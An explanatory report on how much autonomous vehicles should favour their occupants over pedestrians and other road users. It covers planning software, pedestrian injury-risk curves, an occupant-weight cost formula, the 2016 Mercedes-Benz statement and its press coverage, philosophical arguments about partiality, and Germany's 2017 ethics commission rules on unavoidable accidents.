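# How much autonomous vehicles should favour their occupants over pedestrians and other road users

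## What it means for a driverless car to favour its occupants

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without a human driver, within stated conditions such as a mapped city or a range of weather. The occupants are the people inside a car that runs on such a system. Outside road users are pedestrians, cyclists, and everyone in other vehicles. Pedestrians and cyclists are also called vulnerable road users because they have no vehicle body around them.

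Much of what a driverless car does shifts a little risk between its occupants and other road users. Driving closer to the kerb, for example, moves the occupants away from oncoming traffic but brings the car nearer to people on the pavement. Human drivers make such choices instantly and by habit. A company that writes or trains driving software makes them in advance for thousands of cars, so people can ask how far the software may favour the occupants.

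### How the car senses, predicts and plans

The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes how engineers traditionally built driving software as a chain of separate parts. Perception identifies what surrounds the car, prediction estimates where those things will go, planning sets the path and speed, and control turns the plan into steering and braking.

Waymo, the Alphabet company that leads the American market, uses three kinds of sensor, described in its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Lidar, which times reflected laser pulses, measures shapes and distances. Cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar tracks speed, even through heavy rain, fog or dust. The cars also use a detailed stored map of the streets.

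When a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, the perception software classifies the new shape as a person and measures its position and speed. The prediction software then has to allow for the person stopping, carrying on or jumping back. Planning follows, conventionally in the three stages that *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) lists: path planning finds the way to the destination, behaviour planning selects a manoeuvre (often with probabilistic models, because other people's actions are uncertain), and motion planning sets the exact line and speed. A preference between people would most obviously take effect in the motion planner, which compares possible paths and speeds and picks one.

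Newer systems learn most of this from data, with the parts trained together. In Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), a single large model combines the sensor data, predicts what other road users will do and generates candidate paths. A separate layer then checks each path against physical limits, traffic law and other criteria. Tesla describes its system in similar terms, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Waymo trains its driving model partly with rewards and penalties in simulation, and an automated critic grades the driving for safety, legality, smoothness and comfort. Waymo does not state in either post how harm to a rider compares with harm to a pedestrian in those grades.

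### Who rides without a driver in late 2026

Nearly all driverless cars today are taxis. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, counts about 4,000 to 4,500 Waymo vehicles across 15 American metropolitan areas in October 2026. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, relays a report that the company wants five times as many within 14 months. Tesla's operation is much smaller. Fort Worth became the seventh city where its taxis run with no safety monitor aboard, according to an early November notice from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026). Zoox has begun driving its staff and their families and friends around Los Angeles, according to TrustList's *Zoox robotaxis start driving in Los Angeles, beginning in Santa Monica* (2026). In Germany, whose ethics rules this report discusses later, Waymo had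 not yet begun mapping streets or testing with specialist drivers at the wheel as of late August, but planned to start both within weeks, according to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026).

Private ownership of driverless cars has barely started. Tesla may deliver its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, to buyers by the end of the year, but Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, says they will not be able to use it. So for now, the occupant whom a driverless car might favour is a paying passenger rather than the car's owner, and often the car is empty. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, but Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found from state data that its cars carry no passenger for nearly half the miles they drive.

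### Why the two sides are unequal

Injury depends heavily on how suddenly a body changes speed. Suppose an 1,800 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h and, for simplicity, the two move off together. By conservation of momentum, their shared speed is 48 km/h, so the car slows by 2 km/h while the pedestrian speeds up by 48 km/h. Road Safety Foundation's *Determining Safe Speeds* (2025) likewise describes the car's change of speed as close to zero and the pedestrian's as roughly the whole speed of the car.

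Occupants also have belts, airbags and a body shell that crumples around them. Lübbe, Wu and Jeppsson (2022), in *Safe speeds*, used German crash records to estimate the closing speed (the relative speed between the two parties) at which a person colliding with the front of a car has a 10% risk of serious injury. It was 29 km/h for pedestrians, 44 km/h for cyclists and 112 km/h for car drivers, the last equivalent to two cars meeting head-on at 56 km/h each.

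Cars protect their occupants less well in side impacts than in frontal ones. In British crashes that the Road Safety Foundation reviews, among injured, belted drivers whose cars changed speed by 30 mph (48 km/h), about 3% of those in frontal impacts died, compared with 25% of those in side impacts. A swerve that turns the car's side towards crossing traffic can therefore be far more dangerous for the occupants than a swerve into a hedge.

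The best recent American figures for pedestrians come from *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States* (Monfort and Mueller, 2025). It analysed 202 crashes in which the front of a vehicle struck someone aged 16 or over, and weighted the cases to match national injury records. The table combines its estimates with those in *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024), a summary from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which employs Monfort and Mueller.

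| Impact speed | Struck pedestrian's risk of death |
|---|---|
| 32 km/h (20 mph) | 1% |
| 50 km/h (31 mph) | 10% |
| 56 km/h (35 mph) | 19% |
| 59 km/h (37 mph) | 25% |
| 68 km/h (42 mph) | 50% |
| 77 km/h (48 mph) | 75% |
| 86 km/h (53 mph) | 90% |

The curve is logistic, so each extra km/h multiplies the odds of death by a constant, here about 1.13, and an extra ten km/h multiplies them by about 3.4. The steepness is uncertain because there were so few crashes. The 95% interval on the constant is 1.09 to 1.20, which gives a factor of roughly 2.4 to 6 for the same ten km/h. At 32 km/h, 1% of those struck die and 18% suffer a serious injury. Taller vehicles cause more serious injuries, and going from a median car's front end to a median pickup's raised the risk of serious injury from 29% to 60%.

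Much lower survival estimates still circulate. A Toronto study of speed limits, *Effect of reducing the posted speed limit to 30 km per hour*, repeats the claim that fewer than 20% of people survive being hit at 50 km/h, whereas Monfort and Mueller estimate that 90% do. According to the Road Safety Foundation, the likely reason for such gaps is that minor crashes often went unreported, so early estimates overstated the share of victims who died.

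### Three situations that people confuse

In a dilemma situation, every available action seriously harms someone, and the choice of action determines only who is harmed. For example, a lorry might shed its load in front of a car that cannot stop in time, with a cyclist on one side and a concrete wall on the other. This is a version of the trolley problem, and it is what most people picture when they think about whom a driverless car should favour.

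The case of the pedestrian behind the van belongs to a different class, emergencies with uncertain outcomes. Braking may stop the car in time or only slow it, the pedestrian may jump back, and a swerve may end harmlessly on the verge or against a tree. The planner has to choose based on probabilities, and there may well be no injuries whichever option it chooses.

A car also divides risk between its occupants and other road users during routine driving. When it overtakes a cyclist on a two-way road, a wider gap is safer for the cyclist but puts the car nearer to oncoming traffic. The risk in one pass is minute, but Waymo alone has driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, and minute risks add up over that distance. Someone could consistently let a car protect its passenger in a true dilemma and still object to its passing every cyclist closely for the passenger's sake, so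 it helps to know which of these cases an argument is about.

### The occupant weight

Partiality means giving one person's safety more weight than another's because of a relationship to that person. Here, the relationship is that the car is carrying the occupant, who may be its owner, a guest or a paying rider. Fitting a seat belt is not partiality, because it protects the wearer without increasing the risk to anyone outside the car. Unequal casualties do not prove partiality either. Even if a car weighed everyone's safety equally, its collisions with pedestrians would still harm them more than its occupants, because pedestrians are easier to injure.

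A single number can express the degree of partiality. Let w, the occupant weight, be how many units of expected harm outside the car count the same as one unit inside. Expected harm is the probability of an injury multiplied by how bad it is, added up over the people exposed. For each available action the planner computes

cost = w × (expected harm inside) + (expected harm outside)

and takes the action with the lowest cost. With w at 1, everyone counts the same. With w at 3, the car would accept up to three units of extra harm outside to avoid one inside.

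Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of a car with one occupant. If the car brakes in a straight line, the pedestrian has a 30% risk of death and the occupant has none. If it swerves, it misses the pedestrian, but the occupant has a 2% risk of dying in a collision with a roadside barrier. These numbers are invented, and the example counts only deaths and assumes that nobody else is near.

- Braking straight costs w × 0 + 0.30 = 0.30.
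- Swerving costs w × 0.02 + 0 = 0.02w.

The car swerves only if 0.02w is less than 0.30, so w must be below 15. This threshold is the harm that swerving prevents outside the car divided by the harm it adds inside it.

Small changes to the scene move the threshold considerably. A second passenger at the same risk halves it to 7.5. If the car is empty, as it is for nearly half of Waymo's miles, it swerves whatever the value of w. If there is one passenger but swerving also carries a 5% risk of killing a cyclist, the threshold is 12.5.

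Impact speed matters more than any of these. On Monfort and Mueller's curve, a 30% risk of death corresponds to an impact at about 61 km/h. If braking slows the car to 50 km/h before it hits, the pedestrian's risk is 10% and the threshold falls to 5. At 32 km/h the risk is 1% and the threshold is 0.5, so even a car that weighs everyone equally brakes straight and hits the pedestrian. With the old survival figure, the risk of death at 50 km/h would be above 80% and the threshold would be more than 40. Two cars with the same w can therefore behave quite differently because their makers trusted different injury statistics. This is one reason why injury prediction matters to the ethics. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (2022), for example, tries to predict injury from impact speed for use in path planning.

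In a pure dilemma with one life on each side, braking would certainly kill the pedestrian and swerving would certainly kill the occupant. The threshold is then exactly 1, so the slightest partiality decides who dies. When the risks are lopsided, as in the earlier swerve example, a wide range of weights leads to the same action.

The formula is a way to measure how much a car favours its occupants, and real driving software may not contain an explicit weight. A learned planner spreads its trade-offs over millions of parameters, but an observer can still infer a weight from what the car does. The formula also treats all road users outside the car alike, so a pedestrian on a crossing counts the same as a driver who has just run a red light. Some people think it should matter who created the danger.

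### Four positions on the scale

Under occupant priority, the car protects its occupants first, however much harm this does to people outside, so w is unlimited. The car in the example would brake in a straight line even if this were certain to kill the pedestrian and swerving carried only a one-in-a-million risk for the passenger. Press reports attributed this view to Mercedes-Benz in 2016.

Limited partiality sets the weight w above 1 but keeps it finite. In the example, the car swerves when w is 3 but not when it is 20, so endorsing "some" preference for passengers does not settle what the car should do.

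Impartiality means setting w to 1. This is harm minimisation, the rule that the car should take the action with the least total expected harm, counting harm to everyone equally.

A car that gives priority to road users outside it has a w below 1. If w is 0.25, for instance, the car accepts up to four units of expected harm to its occupants to spare people outside one unit.

The positions separate more clearly if the occupant's risk from swerving stays at 2% while the pedestrian's risk from straight braking varies.

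| Position | Example weight | Car swerves if the pedestrian's risk of death exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Occupant priority | unlimited | never swerves |
| Limited partiality | 3 | 6% |
| Impartiality | 1 | 2% |
| Priority for outside road users | 0.25 | 0.5% |

On Monfort and Mueller's curve, a 2% risk of death corresponds to an impact at roughly 36 km/h, and a 6% risk to roughly 46 km/h. In this invented scene, the impartial car and the car with a weight of 3 behave differently only within that range of about 10 km/h, since both brake straight at lower impact speeds and both swerve at higher ones.

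## The 2016 Mercedes-Benz statement and the case for putting occupants first

The press attributed occupant priority to Mercedes-Benz based on a few sentences from one manager. Christoph von Hugo, the company's head of driver assistance systems and active safety, gave an interview at the Paris Motor Show in October 2016. Taylor (2016) published the earliest account, *Save the driver, says Benz*, on an Australian motoring site on 5 October. According to the article, Mercedes would program its future Level 4 cars, which drive themselves within stated conditions, to save their occupants.

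Von Hugo argued that a car that is sure of saving one person should "at least save that one", by which he meant the person inside it. He said the car could be sacrificed to spare people outside it, but nobody would know what happened to them afterwards because such situations are often very complex. He also played down the question, saying that Mercedes put 99% of its engineering work into preventing these situations and that he expected them to be much rarer than people believed.

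Car and Driver, an American magazine, ran the story on 7 October, according to Motor Authority, and other outlets picked it up. Jalopnik's *Mercedes Decides Who An Autonomous Car Should Save* repeated the magazine's scenario, in which children run into the road and the car cannot stop, with a speeding truck or a cliff on either side. Jalopnik imagined a millionaire's Mercedes running over orphans. The Register's *Mercedes answers autonomous car moral dilemma* misread "sacrifice the car" to mean that von Hugo valued the vehicle above human life, when he was talking about a car with people in it. The cycling site road.cc expected anger from cyclists and other vulnerable road users, and the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, objected that the rich would be able to buy safety at everyone else's expense. In one of the few sympathetic reports, *Mercedes-Benz's Self-Driving Cars Would Choose Passenger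 Lives Over Bystanders*, Morris (2016) found von Hugo's reasoning "broadly compelling".

### Daimler's reply and what the record supports

Daimler, the parent company, soon denied the story. Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians* printed the company's statement in full. Daimler said that neither programmers nor automated systems have the right to weigh the value of human lives. The company added that it had never made a decision in favour of occupants, and that German law does not permit choosing one person over another. It said its engineers aimed to avoid dilemmas through cautious driving. Beyond that, it would follow the law and whatever society came to accept.

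Daimler told Jalopnik that the press had misquoted von Hugo and left out some of his words, but the statement did not supply them. Bailiwick Express, a news site, reports a different complaint, that the quotations were "out of context", which could be true even if they were word for word what he said. When Jalopnik contacted Car and Driver, the magazine had not heard from Mercedes that anything was wrong.

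The quotations differ very little between outlets. Car and Driver has "one death can be prevented" where Taylor's Australian article has "one thing, one death". Brown, in *Mercedes's Self-Driving Cars Will Kill Pedestrians Over Drivers*, gives a slightly longer version of the passage about sacrificing the car, in which von Hugo mentions the people "you've saved initially". The added "initially" suggests that he meant people whom the car spares at first but who then come to harm some other way.

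This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. WGBH's *Carmakers question the future of the automobile, the driver and the industry* (2016) names Michael Taylor as Car and Driver's reporter in Paris, so the Australian and American articles probably rest on one person's notes. Bailiwick Express and The Register credit the same remarks to a third magazine, Auto Express, and their wording matches the Australian version, which could mean that the magazines attended a group interview or shared copy.

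The sentence that caused the controversy, that all future Mercedes cars "will prioritize" their occupants, is the reporter's paraphrase. Von Hugo's quoted words concern what to do if only one rescue is certain. He probably did argue for saving the occupant in that situation, but the record does not show that Mercedes had adopted a rule, let alone put one into a car. Morris added Daimler's denial to his article on 20 October, but many readers never saw it. A day later, a post on a Utrecht University blog, Responsible Intelligent Systems' *Self-driving Mercedes will be programmed to sacrifice pedestrians to save its passenger(s)* (2016), still reported that Mercedes had taken a side.

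Daimler's reply also left open what its cars would do in an unavoidable crash. Hübner and White (2018) point out in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* that a car in that situation will do something whether or not anyone wrote a rule for it. According to Motor Authority's summary, Mercedes said it would be wrong for a car to actively harm someone in the hope of sparing an occupant. That forbids swerving into a pedestrian, but not braking in a straight line towards one who is already in the way. A car that always brakes in its lane never compares one life with another, yet in the barrier example from the previous section it would do the same thing as an occupant-first car.

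### Saving the person the car is sure of

Von Hugo's argument is interesting whatever Mercedes made of it. Spelled out, it runs:

1. When a car cannot save everyone, it should save the people it is surest of saving.
2. It is surer of saving its occupants than of saving anyone outside.
3. So it should save its occupants.

The second premise has some merit, because the car's software has good information about the car's own speed and structure but can only predict what a pedestrian or a lorry driver will do next. But the premise does not always hold, because sometimes the most certain fact is that a pedestrian will die if the car hits her at 90 km/h.

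The first premise is the bigger problem because it conflates how likely someone is to survive with how much the car's action improves that person's chances. A case from Berkey (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, shows the difference. A small car carrying two people has braked for an animal and stopped across a country road. A driverless SUV with one occupant cannot stop in time and has three options. The last column of the table counts only deaths and leaves out some smaller risks.

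| SUV's action | Risk to its occupant | Risk to others | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit the stopped car | 10% risk of a moderately serious injury | Passenger almost certainly dies | About 1 |
| Swerve into a concrete wall | 2% risk of death, 30% risk of serious injury | None | 0.02 |
| Cross to the far shoulder | 10% risk of a minor injury | 70% chance that a truck swerves into the stopped car, and then a 90% chance that both people in it die | 1.26 |

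Crossing to the far shoulder gives the SUV's occupant the best chance of survival, so von Hugo's rule selects it. But that option is the worst for everyone else, with 63 times as many expected deaths as hitting the wall, which the occupant would have a 98% chance of surviving. On deaths alone, the wall is the best choice for any occupant weight below 50.

Another of Berkey's cases is even more lopsided. A bus with 31 people aboard has strayed into a driverless car's lane on a cliff road. If the car stays in its lane, the bus driver will almost certainly swerve back, with a 90% chance of going over the edge. If the car steers into the rock wall, its single occupant has a 10% risk of death, and there is a 99% chance that everyone on the bus is unharmed. Even assuming that all 31 would die in the remaining 1% of cases, the car would stay in its lane only if it were programmed to give its occupant's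 life about 276 times the weight of each life on the bus.

The best defence of von Hugo is that he was talking about cases where a car's predictions are unreliable. A swerve that spares a pedestrian may send the car into somebody else, or leave the pedestrian in the path of the next vehicle. That is a fair worry, but it should be included in the estimate of expected harm. In the barrier example, swerving spares the pedestrian a 30% risk of death and exposes the occupant to a 2% risk. If the rescue works with probability p, the benefit shrinks to 0.30p, and an impartial car swerves as long as this exceeds 0.02, which is true whenever p is above one in fifteen.

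Once the estimated chances of saving each person account for uncertainty, uncertainty gives no further reason to favour occupants. Suppose a passenger and a pedestrian are in equal danger, and the car has either a 95% chance of saving the passenger or a 60% chance of saving the pedestrian. A car that weighs everyone equally would try to save the passenger. If the probabilities were reversed, it would try to save the pedestrian, as would a car that followed von Hugo's first premise. The argument amounts to minimising harm when the occupants happen to be easier to save.

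Many decent people would still choose to save one occupant for certain over a 60% chance of saving two pedestrians, even though the gamble saves more people on average. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, accepts that this caution can be reasonable when one person makes a single choice. But a designer makes many such choices at once. Over 1,000 independent emergencies of this kind, the cautious rule saves 1,000 people, while the gamble saves about 1,200 and almost certainly more than 1,100. Thoma concludes that the only reasonable attitude for a designer is to be risk-neutral in each choice. Von Hugo's preference for certainty therefore makes more sense for a driver than for a carmaker.

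### The duty to a customer

A better argument for partiality starts from the relationship between the company and the rider. The company takes a fare and carries someone who can neither steer nor brake. Doctors owe their patients more than they owe strangers, and a railway or bus company owes its passengers particular care (a later section covers the law). Perhaps the maker or operator of a driverless car owes its occupants something similar, and may therefore give their safety more weight.

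The medical comparison is weaker support for favouring occupants than it first appears. Hübner and White draw on two cases from the philosopher Philippa Foot. In one, a doctor has enough of a drug to save either one patient who needs a huge dose or five who need less. In the other, the doctor could save five patients by killing one person and using his organs. Foot thought it acceptable to deny the one patient the drug, because the doctor is choosing whom to aid, but wrong to take the organs, because that injures one person to help others. In the first case, a doctor who owes the single patient particular loyalty might be right to give him the drug, but no amount of loyalty would justify taking a stranger's kidney for him.

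Running into a pedestrian may be more like withholding a drug or more like taking an organ, and Hübner and White set out both readings. In Foot's version of the trolley problem, the driver of a runaway tram has to steer towards either five people or one. She thought either course does harm, so the driver faces a conflict between duties not to injure and should hit as few people as possible. On the other reading, a car's designer is like a bystander at a railway switch, so leaving the car on its course counts as failing to help, while swerving into someone who was safe counts as doing harm. Justice Everywhere's *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?* argues that some constraint against doing harm has to apply to these cars but that its exact form is unsettled.

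Both readings rule out mounting the pavement to save a passenger at a pedestrian's expense. They differ on whether the car may brake in a straight line when a pedestrian is in its path. If the designer is a bystander, a duty to customers could justify keeping the car on course, much as a doctor may treat her own patient first. But it is hard to see a company that built the car and sent it down the street as a bystander, because its own product is what endangers the pedestrian. An ambulance crew owes a great deal to the patient in the back, but still may not run over someone on a crossing to reach the hospital sooner.

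Defenders of the customer's claim can reply with a case from another philosopher, Judith Jarvis Thomson. She imagined a runaway tram heading for five railway workers, who know the danger and receive extra pay for it. A mayor could divert it onto a side track, where one person is having a picnic because the mayor invited them and assured them the spot was safe. Thomson thought the picnicker's claim against the mayor was strong enough that the mayor should not divert the tram, even though the five would die. So a relationship can matter even when the choice is between harming one party and harming another, and a paying rider has also been invited and assured of safety.

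But so does nearly everyone else. People on a pavement may reasonably expect to be safe there, and Hübner and White add that these people do not share in the benefits of driverless cars and never agreed to the risk. If anything, they are more like the picnicker than the rider is. A promise to the rider could still tip the balance when the stakes are equal and the car will harm someone whatever it does. That supports a weight only a little above 1, and it does not help in a case like the country road, where one person's 2% risk is weighed against another's life.

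Carmakers might answer that they have always favoured their customers. Large SUVs protect the people inside and are more dangerous to everyone else, yet hardly anyone accuses their makers of wrongdoing. Berkey replies that perhaps people should. Most safety features harm nobody, so buyers are used to treating their own safety as a private matter, but heavy vehicles put other people at risk. The reply is uncomfortable but consistent. The SUV comparison shows that partiality is common on the road, but it doesn't show that partiality is fair.

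Tying the duty to the customer also has odd results. Suppose a mother orders a driverless taxi to bring her son home from school and steps into the road to meet it. She is the customer, while her son agreed to nothing and paid for nothing. If the duty follows the contract, the taxi should protect her over the boy inside. It seems more natural to say that the company owes the boy protection because he is shut in a machine he can't control, but his mother and the stranger crossing behind her can't control it either.

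### Self-preservation by proxy

Few people would blame a driver for failing to steer into a ravine to spare a stranger. If the driver is allowed to save herself, and the car now drives on her behalf, perhaps the car is allowed to save her too. This argument treats the car as the driver's moral proxy, an idea from Millar's *Technology as Moral Proxy* (2015). A moral proxy makes a decision on someone else's behalf, as a relative may do for an unconscious patient, and Millar argues that devices can do this too. In his best-known example, recounted in a post on the Uehiro Centre's Oxford ethics blog, a car approaching a tunnel must either kill a child in the road or swerve into the tunnel wall and kill the driver. Millar sees no single right answer and would let owners choose.

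Millar is not defending occupant priority, since an owner might well choose to die for the child. But his idea lends itself to an argument for it:

1. In an emergency, a person may put her own survival ahead of a stranger's.
2. A driverless car makes the emergency decision on its occupant's behalf.
3. Whoever decides on someone's behalf may do what that person could permissibly have done.
4. So the car may put its occupant's survival first.

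Kauppinen, in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, gives reasons to doubt nearly every step. The permission in the first premise is narrower than it sounds. Kauppinen imagines Sherry, a careful driver whose well-kept car goes out of control and heads for Peter, who is sunbathing in a park. She can let it hit him or steer into a ravine at mortal risk to herself. Kauppinen leaves open whether she may stay on course, because requiring her to steer away might be too demanding, but he denies that she may steer towards Peter to avoid the ravine. Even the generous version of the permission therefore covers only staying on course when the alternative is grave danger to oneself. It probably does not cover a driver who refuses a 2% risk of death to spare someone else a 30% risk.

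The third premise is weaker. Suppose that a stranger with a remote control could send Sherry's car either way. Kauppinen argues that the stranger would have to choose the ravine, because Sherry chose to do something dangerous, however carefully, and Peter did not. If one of them must be harmed, it is fairer that it be Sherry. Her permission to save her own life does not extend to the stranger, whose life is not at stake. Someone who programs a car in an office is in the same position as the stranger, so Kauppinen thinks that cars should by default put more of the risk on their users, which means an occupant weight below 1. Because a careful user bears only slight responsibility, he suggests that the car might even draw lots, risking the user's life perhaps four times out of five and the bystander's otherwise.

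This argument relies heavily on the idea that riding in a car makes a person responsible for the danger. The philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin disagree. They argue that a person whose car crashes did nothing that other users don't do every day, and was simply unlucky. Kauppinen replies that he is asking who should bear an unavoidable burden, not who is to blame. He thinks it matters that the user could foresee the burden and chose to ride.

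That reply works fairly well for an adult who owns the car and takes it out for pleasure. It works less well for paying riders, who make up most of today's occupants. They do not maintain the taxi or choose its speed, and they may have no other way home. The reply fails for a child passenger. Kauppinen's own test is whether the person acted voluntarily, could have known of the risk, and had a reasonable alternative. A six-year-old in the back seat did not choose the trip. If the child is the only occupant and the pedestrian is innocent, neither is answerable for the danger, and Kauppinen's fallback rule is to minimise serious harm. The child's presence therefore removes his reason to favour the pedestrian, but it is not a reason to count the child for more than the pedestrian, who may also be a child.

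Whether people's permission to save themselves can pass to a manufacturer depends on why they have it. If it is an excuse for panic, a company that makes the decision months in advance cannot claim it. But perhaps people have it because giving up one's life is too great a sacrifice to demand. The sacrifice is just as great for the occupant whoever makes the decision, so somebody acting for her could surely give the same reason. This is the best answer to Kauppinen. We let a bodyguard put his client first even though he is not in danger himself until he steps in, at least as long as he does not use a passer-by as a shield.

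Kauppinen replies that asking someone to accept almost certain death in the moment is very different from asking her to accept, in advance, a minute chance of dying in a rare kind of accident. Programming a car involves only the second, so the sacrifice is small. That seems right, but it doesn't fully support his conclusion, because the pedestrian's chance of being in this kind of accident is also minute in advance. Comparing these two small risks points towards equal weights more than towards priority for the pedestrian.

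A proxy is also supposed to do what the person it represents would want. If a father is in the car and his daughter is in the road, an occupant-first car would kill her to save him, even though he would want it to swerve. If the daughter is in the car and her father, who owns it, is outside, a car acting as its owner's proxy could sacrifice her, because he is permitted to save himself. A car has no way to know who is related to whom, and a factory setting that ignores what the occupant would choose is a poor proxy.

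Letting owners choose their own setting would meet that objection, and a later section discusses who should decide. Thoma argues that people who call a fixed setting paternalistic assume the choice belonged to the user to begin with. That is usually true in medicine, because the patient's own body is at stake, but in the tunnel case half of the decision is about the child's body.

### The fear that people will refuse to ride

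The remaining argument is that cars should put their occupants first for everyone's sake, not because occupants have any special claim. On this argument, driverless cars will be much safer than human drivers, but people will refuse to buy or ride in cars that might sacrifice them. That refusal would delay the switch from human drivers, and the delay would kill more people than occupant-first programming would.

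Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan are usually cited for this conflict, which they set out in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015). In the expanded 2016 version, which Hübner and White quote, they warned that a law requiring autonomous vehicles to minimise harm could cause more deaths by delaying their adoption than it prevented. Their evidence came from surveys, examined in a later section, in which most people approved of harm-minimising cars but would not buy one.

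Even a short delay in adopting driverless cars can outweigh the lives saved by programming them impartially. Take a hypothetical country with 1,000 road deaths a year, where driverless cars would cut deaths to 200 if they weighed everyone equally and to 220 if they put occupants first. If impartial programming delays the switch by one year, 780 more people die that year than would have died with cars that put occupants first. Impartial cars would then save 20 more lives a year, so it would take 39 years to make up the difference. In general, the rarer dilemma situations are, the fewer lives can be saved by programming cars to handle them well, and the more lives are lost to any delay.

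Rarity also weakens the argument, though, because it means riders have almost nothing to fear. Suppose someone's yearly risk of death is 100 in a million in an ordinary car, 20 in a million in an occupant-first driverless car and 21 in a million in an impartial one. Choosing the impartial car gives up one eightieth of the safety gain. A person who turns it down and keeps driving is making a mistake that better information might correct. Berkey similarly argues that companies should explain how much safer the cars are overall before they conclude that only favouritism will sell them.

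People do not always decide by calculating the risk, and one widely reported case of a car sacrificing its passenger could frighten far more people than the risk justifies. Still, experience since 2016 does not fit the prediction very well. Waymo's driverless taxis already carry a great many passengers, although the company's accounts of its training do not specify how it weighs a rider's safety against a pedestrian's. Those passengers may never have thought about the question, so their willingness to ride does not prove that they accept the uncertainty. But it does suggest that the question deters fewer people in practice than in a survey, at least when they are hiring a ride and not buying a car.

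An argument based on adoption has to consider pedestrians as well as nervous buyers, because pedestrians can also slow the technology down. Hübner and White argue that society will not accept driverless cars that ignore the claims of people who take no part in traffic. The reaction to von Hugo is some evidence for this. The anger came from people who imagined themselves in front of a Mercedes, and Daimler retreated even though its buyers were supposed to want occupant priority. Bailiwick Express quotes the psychologist Joshua Greene, who expected critics to attack carmakers whichever group they favoured, either for being willing to kill their own passengers or for devaluing everyone else.

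Berkey concedes that if the only alternatives were occupant-first cars and no driverless cars at all, he would choose the occupant-first cars, because everyone would be safer than now, even if the wealthy gained most. He doubts that the choice is so stark, but he thinks the companies could make it so. Once one of them sells a car that puts its occupants first, many buyers will choose it, and a rival that doesn't do the same will lose sales without protecting anybody. Berkey concludes that every company has a duty not to be the first to sell such a car, but that if one does, the others are probably free to follow.

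## Germany's ethics commission and people who did not create the risk

Germany had just begun to draw up rules on the same subject when von Hugo gave his interview in Paris. Alexander Dobrindt, the federal transport minister, had appointed an Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, which first met on 30 September 2016, a few days before the press reported von Hugo's remarks. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired it. The fourteen members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a bishop, the president of the main motoring club and Volkswagen's head of research. Renata Jungo Brüngger, the management board member responsible for legal affairs at Daimler, represented that company.

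Dobrindt and Di Fabio presented the results in Berlin on 20 June 2017, according to acatech's *BMVI Ethics Commission publishes automated driving guidelines* (2017). The report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains 20 non-binding rules. Lawmakers later took up several of them, as described in the section on vehicle approval.

### The rules for unavoidable accidents

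Rule 7 puts human life above everything else the law protects. If a car cannot avoid doing some damage, it must accept harm to property or animals when this prevents injury to a person. The commission knew that this could lead to wider harm, since hitting a road tanker might cause an oil spill and damaging a power line might black out a city. It adopted the rule anyway because engineers could implement it and it would help in most cases.

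Rule 8 covers true dilemmas, such as a choice between one life and another. The commission thought these depend too much on the particular situation, including how the people in it behave, for anyone to program an "ethically unquestionable" answer. Under German law, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but a court may decide that she was not culpable. A programmer cannot rely on that leniency, because it is a judgement in hindsight about one person in one emergency.

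Rule 9 has four parts:

- The car must not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.
- Nobody may "offset" victims against one another, meaning treat one person's death as the price of saving others.
- General programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".
- Those involved in creating mobility risks must not sacrifice non-involved parties.

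Even the ban on personal features is harder to apply than it looks. The lawyer Antje von Ungern-Sternberg (2019), in *Tod durch Algorithmus?*, quotes an estimate that when a 20-year-old and a 70-year-old driver collide, the 70-year-old is three times as likely to die. A car that ignores age will underestimate the danger to old people, but one that considers age will more often direct the risk at the young. She would let the software use age to predict injuries but never to decide whose life is worth more.

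None of the three rules mentions occupants. What they imply for occupants depends on who counts as "involved" and on sections 1.6 and 1.7 of the commission's commentary.

### Fewer victims, but no offsetting

Rule 9 seems to forbid trading lives in one sentence and to allow it in the next. Section 1.6 tries to reconcile the two with an argument about what people know in advance:

1. When someone writes the software, nobody knows who will be in a future accident.
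2. Programming that minimises casualties can reduce every road user's risk equally.
3. If it does, it is in everyone's interest beforehand, including the people it later harms.
4. So it does not violate their human dignity, which the first article of Germany's constitution protects.

The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand but lowers everyone's risk of infection. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin had already made a similar argument. Nida-Rümelin spoke to the commission about dilemmas in January 2017.

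The argument works well if people are equally likely to end up in any position. Suppose a car must hit either three people or one, and chance decides where each of the four is standing. Each person's risk beforehand is 75% if the rule is to hit the three and 25% if the rule is to hit the one, so all four should prefer the second rule.

But some people walk more and ride in cars less than others. Suppose driverless cars face 100 dilemmas a year. In 90 of them, a car must kill either its three occupants or one pedestrian. In the other 10, it must kill either its one occupant or three pedestrians. If the cars tossed a coin each time, about 140 occupants and 60 pedestrians would die. If they always spared the larger group, 10 occupants and 90 pedestrians would die. Total deaths would halve, but pedestrian deaths would rise by half. These numbers are invented, but they show that a rule that saves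 lives overall could put someone who walks everywhere and never rides in a car at greater risk. The commission's condition that the risk must fall "in equal measure" would then not hold.

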